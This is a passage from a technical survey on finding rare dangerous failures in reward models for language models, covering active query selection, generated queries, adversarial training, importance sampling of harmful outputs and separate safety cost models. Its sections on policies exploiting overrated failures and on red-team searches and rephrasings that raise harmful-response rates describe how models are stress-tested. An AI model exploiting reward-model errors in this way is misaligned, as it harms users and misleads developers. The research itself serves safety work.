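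The ladder also reduces the risk of getting no finite estimate. The failing response has a 37% chance of losing all 100 direct comparisons. With 50 comparisons on each step of the ladder, the chance that either step has a one-sided result is about 2%. Careless answers also distort the ladder's estimate less. If annotators press the wrong button 1% of the time, the direct estimate tends towards 3.9 and the ladder's towards 4.4.

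Comparing flawed answers with the same intermediate response, such as a vague answer, can help distinguish a spelling slip from dangerous advice. The misspelled answer and the dangerous one both lose to a corrected answer, but the misspelled one beats the vague answer while the dangerous one loses to it.

The method depends on gaps adding up as the Bradley–Terry model requires, but in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* they did not add up for related language models. A developer should therefore use some labels on the direct comparison as a check. The ladder also needs at least one known failure to start from.

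### Failures that the model is confident about

Active selection can fail to find that first example. Suppose a reward model has learned that confident, complete answers usually win, and it compares a confident answer that gives a fatal dose with a hesitant answer that gives the right one. It scores the fatal answer 4 points higher, so the predicted win probability is 98% and the entropy is only 0.13 bits. A rule that selects uncertain pairs will rank this pair below thousands of harmless near-ties.

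Information gain corrects the mistake only if some of the plausible models penalize wrong doses. If all members of an ensemble have learned the same thing from the same labels, they will make the same predictions, and their agreement will look like knowledge. A rule that uses only the design matrix can select the pair if the network's features distinguish the two doses. The largest-gap rule might also select it, because the model's confidence is so high.

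*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) calls such confident errors "unknown unknowns". Its example is a classifier for hate speech, which appears on fewer than 0.1% of web pages. If the classifier classifies 95% of the pages of each kind correctly, someone checking random pages has to inspect about 20,000 to find one page of hate speech that it missed, and will also find about 1,000 false alarms. When the researchers paid people to look for pages that the classifier would get wrong, it misclassified 27% of the submissions, compared with 9% of pages in a sample spread evenly over its confidence scores. The classifier had been completely confident in a quarter of the errors that people found.

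Two of the same researchers, Attenberg and Provost (2009), had earlier asked whether people's time is better spent labelling or searching. In *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, they trained classifiers to recognise rare kinds of text, including pages that advertisers want to avoid. In one test they varied the ratio of ordinary to target pages from 5:1 to 10,000:1. At the highest ratio, neither random selection nor uncertainty sampling reliably found even one target page in 10,000 draws. In another test, with newsgroup posts at about 80:1, uncertainty sampling improved the classifier quickly and then stalled. Some of the target posts lay in regions where the classifier confidently predicted there were none, so the method reached them only after using up the less certain posts.

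Searching for examples of each class improved the classifiers much faster. On the newsgroup posts, it remained worthwhile until finding one example took about as much effort as labeling eight. At that level of effort, searching first and then using uncertainty sampling to refine the boundary worked even better. However, Attenberg and Provost simulated searching by drawing random examples from the known members of each class, whereas real searchers find the kinds of failure they can think of.

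*Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) tested what happens after such a one-sided search. The task was to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.3% of a collection of social media comments. The starting set contained 50 examples, all directed at Muslims, and 50 comments outside the target class. Each method then chose another 1,000 comments to label, over ten rounds. The researchers measured how much of the hate speech against other religions in new comments the final classifier recognised, averaged over 25 runs.

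Least-confidence sampling, which selects the comments whose predicted class is most uncertain, produced a classifier that recognised 2%. Random selection produced one that recognised 17%. The best result, 55%, came from discriminative active learning, which trains a second classifier to tell labelled from unlabelled comments and then selects those least like the labelled ones. It found 101 new examples of hate speech, 94 of which concerned the omitted religions. Least-confidence sampling found 69, mostly of the kind the classifier could already recognise.

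Overall scores did not show much of this. Discriminative active learning had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.16, and one of its variants scored 0.14 even though it recognised only 12% of the omitted hate speech. Every method also had precision below 0.2, so even the best classifier raised many false alarms.

Uncertainty sampling does much better in some other settings. Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020), in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, used it to find pairs of questions with the same meaning, which made up fewer than one in 100,000 pairs. Starting from a seed set, it reached an average precision of 32.5%, compared with 2.4% for the best model trained on the original dataset. For images, *Positive-First Most Ambiguous* (2026) reports that an uncertainty rule scored 0.90 for covering rare classes, compared with 0.11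 for random selection and 0.10 for discriminative active learning. When Silcock and Löwe repeated their experiment with news articles, every active method recovered 86% to 91% of the omitted topic.

The difference probably depends on how well the features separate the target class. When they separate it clearly, the model can recognise the rest of the class from a few examples, and uncertainty sampling works well. Otherwise, the model remains confident that unfamiliar failures are harmless. Silcock and Löwe suggest a similar explanation but note that two datasets aren't enough to confirm it. Dangerous responses probably resemble the hate speech more than the news articles, since they take many forms and often read like good answers. In all these experiments, models classified single items or judged whether two questions matched, so the results don't directly show how a reward model trained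 on preferences would behave.

Training the policy can make failures that the reward model overrates more common. Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, argues that reward models are trained on too few rare cases and that policies learn to exploit the resulting errors. The paper offers no experiments, but the formula for the best policy shows how large the effect could be. If the reward model overrates a failure by 1 and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the failure by about 22,000. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would become 69%. New comparisons of the trained policy's outputs would expose the problem at once, but a developer who stops after one round of labels would never collect them.

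### What more labels cannot settle

A failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000 is still identifiable from random pairs, even if the number of comparisons needed is impractical. Other failures cannot be identified from any number of comparisons. Suppose that all training prompts are in English. One reward function penalises dangerous doses in every language, and another penalises them only in English. The two functions assign the same win probability to each training comparison, so they would fit even infinitely many labels equally well.

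Skalse and colleagues call the reward partially identifiable in such cases. The data are sufficient for a given purpose only if every reward function that fits them leads to the same result. The two reward functions are interchangeable for choosing the best policy on English prompts, but one of them would allow a fatal answer on Swahili prompts.

Skalse and colleagues' theorems cover tasks in which an agent takes a series of steps. In these tasks, noisy comparisons of complete attempts determine the reward, except for reshaping that never alters the best policy and any change to the reward of steps that the agent cannot reach in the training environment. Skalse and colleagues conclude that no guarantee is possible if the agent later works where very different situations are reachable, and that the learned reward will then mostly reflect how the learning algorithm happens to generalise.

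For a language model, the equivalent of an unreachable step is a kind of prompt or response that the design never includes. The policy may receive such prompts as soon as the public starts using it, and further training may lead it to produce responses that the original model never gave. A network that has learned from English comparisons what makes a dose dangerous may well apply this in Swahili, but those comparisons provide no evidence that it does.

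Skalse and colleagues suggest that data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity, whereas different kinds of data from the same environment tend to leave similar gaps. In the language example, a few hundred discordant pairs in Swahili would distinguish the two reward functions, but another million English labels could not. The developer still has to think of testing Swahili, and has to find or deliberately create responses in which the failure occurs.

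## Generating queries that expose rare failures

If no response in the candidate pool recommends a fatal dose, no selection rule can choose one for an annotator to judge, so the developer has to create such responses. This makes rare failures much easier to find, but the resulting data no longer show how often they happen.

### Asking about imagined behaviour

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea for agents that act in an environment, such as one driving a simulated car. Its method, ReQueST, generates hypothetical trajectories (sequences of situations and actions) for a user to evaluate before the agent has experienced anything similar.

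It starts with a generative model that produces plausible situations and predicts what follows each action. The researchers trained it on recordings of mostly random behaviour. ReQueST then searches for the trajectory τ with the largest value of

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how useful the query would be, p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the generative model, and λ sets the penalty for being unrealistic. There are four versions of J, and each produces its own queries.

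| Query objective | What it is meant to find |
|---|---|
| High uncertainty, measured by disagreement in an ensemble of reward models | Behaviour whose label would change the reward model |
| High predicted reward | Bad behaviour that the reward model overrates |
| Low predicted reward | Unsafe states, which are otherwise scarce in the data |
| Novelty, measured by distance from labelled trajectories | Behaviour that the other objectives miss while the reward model is still poor |

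The second objective can find the confident mistakes that uncertainty sampling passes over, such as a fatal answer with a very high score.

In ReQueST, the user labelled each transition, or single step, as good, neutral or unsafe instead of making comparisons. Unlike a comparison, these labels can show that two options are both unsafe. Reddy and colleagues note that users could also compare the trajectories that ReQueST generates.

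In the navigation task used to test ReQueST, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. The agent started in a corner of the map far from the trap during training, and in the corner near the trap during the test. ReQueST's reward model learned to recognise all the unsafe states without the agent visiting any of them, and the final agent never entered the trap. Two baselines, whose queries covered only trajectories the agent had followed in training, learned to recognise none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

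This task suited ReQueST because the trap was easy to reach. The researchers set λ to zero and let a query move the agent anywhere on the map in one step. In a racing game, by contrast, queries worked best when they had to obey the learned dynamics. Removing the low-reward objective hurt most there, because unsafe states rarely appeared in queries that weren't designed to find them. When the navigation agent started in the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the baselines. Invented queries are therefore most useful when the system will later face situations missing from its training data.

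The generative model also limits which queries the method can produce. In a test with handwritten digits, the starting labels covered only 5 to 9 and the test only 0 to 4, but the researchers had trained the generative model on images of all ten digits. All the users were simulated, so the tests don't show whether people could label strange or blurry scenes.

### A test with human annotators

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with human feedback. The agent saw a 3D arena in first person and had to collect three apples without falling off the edge. In a second version, it had to avoid touching blocks that controlled its reward signal.

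Twenty contractors, instructed to stay safe, spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the generative model. One contractor then spent 10 hours giving feedback. This person watched short generated clips and drew a curve showing how good each moment was, rather than labelling single steps. The first 500 curves covered clips of random actions, and the other 200 covered clips that the reward model scored especially high or low.

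In the version with the edge, the method led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than standard reinforcement learning. The unsafe events that did occur with the method were all mistakes the contractors made while exploring. Its agent ate two of the three apples on average. The standard agent ate all three, but fell at least 900 times while learning.

Removing the recordings of the contractors' falls did not significantly affect the agent's safety, so the reward model must have learned about the edge from scenes near it. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some dangers have no such warning zone, as when a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor. Text can pose the same problem, since a correct dose and a lethal one may differ by a single digit. The method also requires people to recognise an unsafe state.

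The researchers also trained an agent using the original three labels, and it barely managed to eat one apple. Random queries can miss rare good events as easily as rare bad ones. Here, only about 10 of the first 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had almost no examples of success.

### Searching for a reward model's mistakes

Developers working with text can use the language model as a generative model of responses instead of building a simulator, but they need a way to steer it towards responses that the reward model gets wrong. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes a method for this called REFORM.

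One method uses a reward model, its preference data, and two policies. One policy follows the preferences and writes good responses, while the other follows the reversed preferences and writes bad ones. As each policy writes, the method favours continuations that the reward model wrongly scores low for the good policy or high for the bad one. A fluency term keeps the text readable. The output is a good response that scores below the original bad one, or a bad response that scores above the original good one. The developer adds these pairs to the data with the correct labels and retrains the reward model.

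REFORM begins with the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which are those the reward model orders correctly with the most confidence. Uncertainty sampling would skip these pairs. REFORM adds up to two new pairs for each one, which increased the size of the datasets by about 10%.

No annotator sees the new pairs, because the label depends only on which policy wrote the response. This saves work, but if the good policy writes something dangerous and the reward model correctly gives it a low score, REFORM will treat the score as a mistake and train the reward model to raise it. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to measure how often the responses were of the intended kind, and suggest that human annotators could label the examples in practice.

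In tests on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data and on BeaverTails, another safety dataset, the method found underrated good responses more effectively than random edits or an AI model that changed chosen attributes of the text. It was only about as effective as these alternatives at finding overrated bad responses, which are the more dangerous mistake.

The researchers then altered test responses by padding them, or by misspelling, repeating or capitalising harmful words. On average, the retrained reward models lost less accuracy than the originals, but not when words were capitalised. The test changed only the form of responses, so it provides little evidence about errors of substance, such as a wrong dose. On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell after retraining from 63.28% to 62.69% on Anthropic's data and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these drops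 amount to three and about nine pairs respectively, and could be due to chance.

### Paying people to find failures

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) relied mainly on people to search for failures. They trained a classifier to block story continuations in which a character is injured. Contractors then wrote continuations that they thought included an injury but that the classifier rated as safe. The researchers labelled these examples, added them to the training data, and repeated the process with automatic paraphrases and then with an editing tool that helped the contractors.

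Contractors took longer to find each mistake in the final classifier than in the original. The average time rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The remaining mistakes also seemed somewhat less severe, although contractors tended to submit borderline cases, and the researchers found more serious mistakes when they searched themselves.

Adversarial training did not visibly improve the classifier on ordinary text. Of 100,033 new examples, 2,447 contained an injury. The original classifier missed two, and the later versions missed two or three. Even if adversarial training had halved the true miss rate, the expected count would have dropped only from two to one, which this test could not have detected. The time it takes to find a mistake is a more sensitive measure, but it depends on who is searching and what they think to try.

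### Correcting for an altered distribution

In Ziegler and colleagues' ordinary test data, 2.4% of the examples contained an injury, compared with 84% in the final set that contractors wrote with the tool. Anyone who mistook the second set for a random sample would overestimate the frequency of injuries by a factor of 35.

More frequent failures make it easier to learn a penalty for them. Suppose a developer alters a medical assistant so that 20% of its responses contain a dangerous dose, compared with 1 in 10,000 before. Pairing each altered response with an ordinary one gives 100 pairs in which only one response contains a dangerous dose in about 500 comparisons, instead of 500,000. The drawback is that annotators see far more harmful material.

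This does not in itself bias a Bradley–Terry fit, because the likelihood describes which response wins a given pair, not how often the pair comes up. But the mix of pairs does affect the result if the model cannot express the true reward, as Gopalan and colleagues showed for DPO. Altered responses that are also clumsy or odd can also bias the fit, because annotators may be rejecting the style instead of the dose. Pairs that differ only in the dose would avoid that problem.

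Estimating how often the failure happens, or how much harm it does on average, does require a correction. Importance sampling gives every response a weight equal to its probability under the original policy, p, divided by its probability under the altered policy, q. With k responses drawn from the altered policy, the estimated failure rate is

(1/k) Σᵢ (p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)) · h(xᵢ)

where h is 1 if response xᵢ fails and 0 otherwise. In the example, each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. Among 500 altered responses, about 100 will fail, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which is correct. Its typical error is about 9%. Reaching the same precision with the original policy would take 1.25 million responses.

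That is close to the best case, because the altered policy makes every failure more likely by the same factor. Suppose instead that half of the failures are overdoses, half are missed drug interactions, and the alteration makes only overdoses more common.

| Response | Original policy | Altered policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose | 0.005% | 20% | 0.00025 |
| Missed interaction | 0.005% | 0.001% | 5 |

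In 99.5% of samples of 500, no missed interaction appears, and the estimate is about 0.00005, half the true rate. If one does appear, it adds 5/500 = 0.01, and the estimate is about 100 times too high. The method is still unbiased, since these errors cancel out over many repetitions, but its variance is now 2.5 times that of ordinary sampling. The developer gets no warning, because in almost every sample all the failures are overdoses with equal weights, so the calculated error is still only 9%. If the altered policy never missed an interaction, even unlimited samples would give half the true rate.

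A common safeguard is to draw some of the responses from the original policy. If half come from each policy, no weight can exceed 2. In the example, the variance is then slightly lower than with ordinary sampling, but most of the saving is lost.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability that a language model responds harmfully to a given prompt. The developer needs access to the model's weights and an AI judge that decides whether a response is harmful.

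Long responses make the weights hard to control, because the weight of a text is the product of the probability ratios of its tokens. If p/q is 1.1 for each of 100 tokens, the weight is almost 14,000. The researchers therefore blend the altered model with the original and can switch back to the original after the first few tokens, which makes every later ratio 1. They tune these settings on a subset of the prompts to keep the variance low.

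In tests of five models on 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when sampled once per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when sampled 10,000 times per request. Importance sampling matched the probabilities estimated from those 10,000 responses with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and the paper reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

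At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, though, a sample of 10,000 ordinary responses contains only one failure on average and none 37% of the time. The comparison also leaves out requests for which ordinary sampling found no failure. The benchmark is therefore least reliable for the rarest failures, as Angell and colleagues partly acknowledge. If the judge wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000, a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 will also appear 11 times as high, and taking more samples won't correct the error.

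The estimated probability of a harmful response to one prompt may not hold for a slightly different prompt. In one study, an AI model rephrased each request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rephrasing. A developer building the candidate pool therefore needs to give prompts as much attention as responses.

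*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to estimate the probability that a random input leads a model to output a particular token, when such inputs are rare and the model always chooses the most likely next token. Wu and Hilton used models with one, two or four layers and target probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, too few for random sampling to find most of the targets. They obtained the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion random inputs.

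Importance sampling gave the best estimates, but it works only if the search finds an input that produces the target output. Activation extrapolation was less accurate but does not need such an input. It fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that activity would lead to the rare output. Wu and Hilton also point out that training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to finding failures and training on them, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Training against an extrapolated estimate might reduce failures that no search has found.

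Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often estimates the probability of the rarest targets as exactly zero. Their method splits the rare event into a series of more common ones. Reaching a probability of 1 in 10,000, for example, could take four stages, with one in ten samples passing each stage. The method discards the samples that fail a stage, copies and varies the rest, and multiplies the pass rates to estimate the event's probability. It works on the model's internal activity instead of text.

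In most of their tests on small models, this was more accurate than the best extrapolation method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted far more, extrapolation could do better because it tended to overestimate. Overestimates may be more acceptable to a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release than to one deciding how to divide a labelling budget.

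*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), by Liu, Didier and colleagues, samples only from the original model, not an altered one, and regularly shifts sampling towards unfinished responses that seem likely to end in the failure. The paper reports more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling on safety tasks with both small and large models. However, if the early part of a response gives no hint of the failure, the method has little basis for choosing which responses to favour.

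To decide which failures deserve labels, a developer also needs to know how often they will occur across many prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of a behaviour for each of a few hundred prompts and uses the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest one in a much larger set. The forecast assumes that −log p, where p is the behaviour's probability on the worst prompt, shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. If p is 0.1% for 100 prompts and 1% for 1,000, that factor is two-thirds, and the forecast is 4.6% for 10,000 prompts and 13% for 100,000.

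In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The forecasts depend on future prompts resembling the tested ones, which may not hold if users adapt their requests to the model. Jones and colleagues contrast forecasting with searching directly for failures, which can find cases too rare to occur in practice and miss others by searching the wrong kinds of prompts.

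## Reward accuracy where errors are dangerous

A developer who has found or created dangerous responses still has to decide how many labels to collect for them, and average accuracy is a poor guide to that decision. Suppose 1% of a medical assistant's responses contain a dangerous dose, and the developer tests two reward models on random pairs of responses.

| Reward model | Correct when both responses are sound | Correct when one response is dangerous | Correct on all random pairs |
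|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 88.8% |
| B | 88% | 99% | 88.2% |

Model A has the higher average accuracy, although in pairs with exactly one dangerous response, it scores that response higher 70% of the time. Only 2% of random pairs are of this kind, so these mistakes hardly change the average.

Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, had the same problem with a simulated robot that tosses an object into baskets. Random actions mostly missed the object, so a random test set would have measured accuracy on uninteresting attempts. Bıyık therefore tested on attempts that differed by at least a set distance. With too many test cases, random queries could look as good as active selection, because most of the test would be failed tosses, which were also common in training.

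A reward model's errors are most dangerous on harmful responses and on the responses it scores highest. High scores matter because optimisation selects for them. Best-of-N selection, for example, generates N responses and returns the one with the highest score. The worst error is overrating a harmful response, because many high-scoring responses are harmless and harmful responses with very low scores are rarely selected. If 1% of responses gave a dangerous dose and the reward model always scored those highest, best-of-16 selection would return one 15% of the time and best-of-64 selection 47% of the time.

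### Weighting the errors that matter

In a linear reward model, the variance of a predicted gap depends on the pair's feature difference z. A developer can list the pairs whose gaps must be accurate, whether or not annotators will label those pairs, and let W be the average of zzᵀ over the list. The design that minimises the average variance on the list, leaving out the factor p(1 − p), is the one with the smallest value of

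tr(WΣ⁺)

where Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the labelled pairs and Σ⁺ is its pseudo-inverse. Statisticians call this V-optimality. *The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) describes the weight matrix as encoding how much accuracy matters in each direction of the parameters. As with D-optimality, finding the best set exactly is usually impractical, so developers rely on approximations.

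Suppose that half of the assistant's responses are clear and 1 in 10,000 contains a dangerous dose, and that each labelled pair differs in only one of these features. If W gives clarity the weight w₁ and danger the weight w₂, and a share s of the labels goes to danger, the criterion is

w₁/(1 − s) + w₂/s

The best shares are proportional to the square roots of the weights. With 1,000 labels and nearly even matches, this gives the following results.

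| Weight on clarity | Weight on danger | Labels spent on danger | Standard error for danger | Standard error for clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0001 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.064 |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 167 | 0.15 | 0.069 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 500 | 0.089 | 0.089 |

Raising the weight on danger a hundredfold reduces the standard error for danger by two-thirds and increases the standard error for clarity by only 8%. In practice, a dangerous response and a sound one are rarely evenly matched, so the errors for danger would be larger.

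The pseudo-inverse can make a bad design look good, because it is zero in any direction the design doesn't cover. With the weights in the first row, a design with no danger pairs would have a criterion of 0.25, compared with 0.26 for the best design that covers both features. The developer must therefore require the design to cover every direction in W, or add a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ so that leaving a direction out raises the criterion.

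### Why policy weights neglect rare harm

The weights in the first row are the variances of the two features under the policy. Han and colleagues' trace criterion weights errors in a similar way. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does too, using a W proportional to the covariance of the response features under the policy. A failure with probability q adds only about q to that covariance, so a rare failure gets little weight however harmful it is. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result. Because of the square root, the failure in the example still gets 2% of the labels, about 100 times its share of random pairs.

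The formula also relies on the small-error approximation, which becomes inaccurate when training makes an overrated failure common. Suppose again that the best policy produces a failure with probability 1 in 10,000 and that the KL penalty has strength 0.1. The approximation predicts the same shortfall whether the reward model overrates or underrates the failure by a given amount, but the actual shortfalls are very different.

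| Error in the failure's reward | Approximate shortfall | Actual shortfall | Resulting failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underrated by 1 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | Almost 0 |
| Overrated by 1 | 0.0005 | 0.57 | 69% |

The approximation is therefore too low by a factor of more than 1,000 in the case that matters most. To prevent such errors, a developer has to give harmful responses more weight than they would get based on frequency alone.

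Moving labels towards dangerous pairs can also distort the reward if an AI judge supplies the labels. Suppose the judge overestimates the sound response's chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points on 99% of pairs and underestimates it by 9.9 points on the other 1%. Its errors average out to zero on ordinary data, but if the design draws half of all comparisons from that 1%, the average error becomes −4.9 points. Du and colleagues show that this distortion can occur even when the judge's probabilities are well calibrated on ordinary pairs.

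Their method uses labels from humans and the judge to estimate both the reward and the judge's deviation from human preferences. It favours pairs that are still informative about human preferences after accounting for this deviation. On Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, it reduced the average regret of a proxy policy by 29.1% compared with a design that ignored the deviation when choosing pairs. The data cover general preferences, so the gain on dangerous responses could differ.

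### Errors among the highest scores

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study how reward-model errors affect best-of-N selection. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of the responses at quantile u of the reward model's scores, where u = 1 is the top. The average quality of the selected response is

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · uᴺ⁻¹ du

As N grows, the weight N · uᴺ⁻¹ concentrates near u = 1. When N is 64, almost half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores. An error confined to the top 0.1% of scores can affect up to 0.4% of selections when N is 4 and up to 63% when N is 1,000. A test with only a few responses per prompt can therefore miss an error that will show up in a large search.

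Whether quality eventually falls depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution that is the same for all responses, quality keeps rising with N. If large errors are somewhat more common, as in a Laplace distribution, quality levels off. If they are much more common, the highest scores mostly reflect errors, and quality falls back towards that of a random response.

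Even normally distributed errors can make selection worse than random choice if they vary most for the worst responses. An extremely high score is then more likely to come from a bad response with a huge error than from a good response with a small one. In one simulation with such errors, quality fell as N grew even though the reward model's rank accuracy was 0.83.

The researchers also tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all involving writing code, the highest-scoring eighth of responses were correct less often than responses overall. With Starling-7B, for instance, choosing the highest-scoring of the 32 responses lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points compared with choosing at random.

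Gui and colleagues then used half of the data to decide where to limit N and the other half to check the benefit. In the six problem cases, limiting N improved accuracy by 9.2 points over best-of-32 selection. Quality in the top eighth predicted very well where a limit would help, but ordinary rank accuracy did about as well, so a good average has some value as a safety check. These tests measure correctness, not harm, and 32 responses per prompt can't show what happens in the top 0.1%.

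To make the reward model more accurate on the responses it scores highest, a developer could build W from pairs that compare those responses with ordinary ones. The developer would need to update W after every refit, because the new reward model may give its highest scores to different responses.

### Avoiding dangerous queries or seeking them

When the annotator bears the risk, a good design avoids dangerous regions after finding them. In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) studied people's preferences among the gaits of a motorised exoskeleton that helps people with paralysis walk. Users had to try each gait to judge it, and some gaits could feel unsafe.

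After trying each gait, the user labeled it very bad, bad, neutral or good. "Very bad" meant that the user felt unsafe, or so uncomfortable that they never wanted to repeat the gait. The user could also compare each gait with the previous one. The labels locate the boundary of the unsafe region, which comparisons alone cannot reveal.

The algorithm estimates the user's utility for each gait, with a standard deviation for its uncertainty. It considers only gaits for which

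estimated utility + λ · standard deviation > b

where b is the boundary of the "very bad" category and λ sets the level of caution. Among these gaits, it selects the one with the highest expected information gain. Suppose b is 0 and a gait has an estimate of −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6. If λ is 0.45, the total is 0.07 and the user may have to try the gait. If λ is −0.45, the total is −0.47 and the algorithm rules it out.

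In simulations with 50 artificial utility functions, lower values of λ led to fewer queries in the region to avoid. With λ at −0.45, the algorithm predicted preferences outside that region about as well as it did without any restriction, and it predicted category labels slightly better.

Three people without disabilities then tested the method on an exoskeleton called Atalante. Each tried 30 gaits for training and 10 for validation, out of 1,750 possible ones. Most predicted categories were within one step of the user's label. However, Li and colleagues used the more permissive λ of 0.45 in this experiment. They also excluded gaits predicted to be very bad from the validation, so the test couldn't show how often the algorithm wrongly ruled out a good gait.

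Reading about a fatal dose doesn't expose an annotator to it. If a developer applied the same rule to text, the algorithm would stop generating queries about dangerous responses as soon as it recognised them, and the size of the penalty would remain uncertain. ReQueST deliberately includes behaviour with a low predicted reward in its queries for this reason. For an AI agent that runs commands or controls machinery, the developer should combine the two approaches by seeking out dangerous actions but showing them to annotators in simulations or recordings instead of letting the agent carry them out.

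### Reasons ranked by severity

A comparison can show that a dangerous response is worse than another without showing how bad it is. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) address this in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* by recording why an option lost. In their experiments, a person first drove a car in a learned simulator and deliberately made some mistakes. The program then showed pairs of short clips from these drives and asked whether each clip was safe. It asked which was better only if both were safe.

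A comparison normally gives the preferred option a label of 1. Here, a clip that won because the other was unsafe got 1, but a clip that won for any other reason got only 0.75. If both clips were unsafe, the label was 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label of w pulls the predicted reward gap towards

log(w/(1 − w))

The target reward gap is 1.1 for a label of 0.75 and 2.9 for a label of 0.95, while a label of 1 sets no upper limit. The labels can therefore penalize an answer that recommends a lethal dose more than one with a clumsy sentence, even if both lose every comparison. But the developer chooses the size of the penalty in advance, so it doesn't measure how much people mind each error.

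With 500 queries, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on ordinary preferences. It also slowed down more for turns and earned a lower return than a car trained on preferences that allowed ties. One would expect this trade-off from a larger weight on safety.

The researchers then added potholes and other cars, and asked for the most severe reason in each pair. With only potholes added, reducing the pothole weight from 1 to 0.95 kept the car on the road but led it to hit more potholes. Reducing the grass weight had the opposite effect. Weights can't be set separately when one harm causes another. With other cars on the road, lowering the collision weight slightly, to 0.98, also increased the number of potholes hit, because collisions pushed the car into them.

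The method tolerates errors about style much better than errors about safety. Performance fell only a little when 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips were wrong, but the method failed once more than 15% of the answers about pairs with an unsafe clip were wrong. Two annotators disagreed on only 2% of the pairs with an unsafe clip, compared with 23% of the pairs of safe clips. These disagreement rates exclude ambiguous pairs that either annotator skipped, and medical errors may be much harder to recognise than a car on the grass.

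### Separate scores for safety

Developers can also keep safety out of the preference score and train a separate model for it. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked annotators whether each response was safe across all 14 categories of harm. The annotators then ranked pairs twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model.

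Unlike comparisons, the safety labels can show that both responses are dangerous. Training the cost model involves comparing each response with an imaginary one whose cost is zero. A response labeled unsafe wins this comparison and one labeled safe loses, because a higher cost means more harm. Zero is therefore the boundary between safe and unsafe for every prompt.

Dai and colleagues wanted to maximise reward while keeping every response's harm score at or below zero. This is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average score instead and added an adjustable safety margin. Training raises the penalty on harm when the average exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. Human evaluators found Alpaca-7B more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of this training.

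A model can meet a constraint on average cost and still produce a rare disastrous response. If 9,999 responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 100, the average is −0.99, which satisfies the constraint even with a margin of 0.9. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint, and proposes a high-confidence version. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text. All these methods need a cost model that is accurate on rare harmful responses, so the choice of pairs matters as much as it does for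 a single reward model.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI describes scoring each response to a safety-related prompt for both safety and helpfulness. A truly unsafe response gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one gets a low reward. A lethal answer and an unhelpful one therefore get similar rewards, even though the lethal answer is much worse.

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses a harmfulness score for harmful prompts and a general preference model for harmless and ambiguous ones. It found that this produced a better trade-off between safety and unnecessary refusals than a single preference reward for all prompts.

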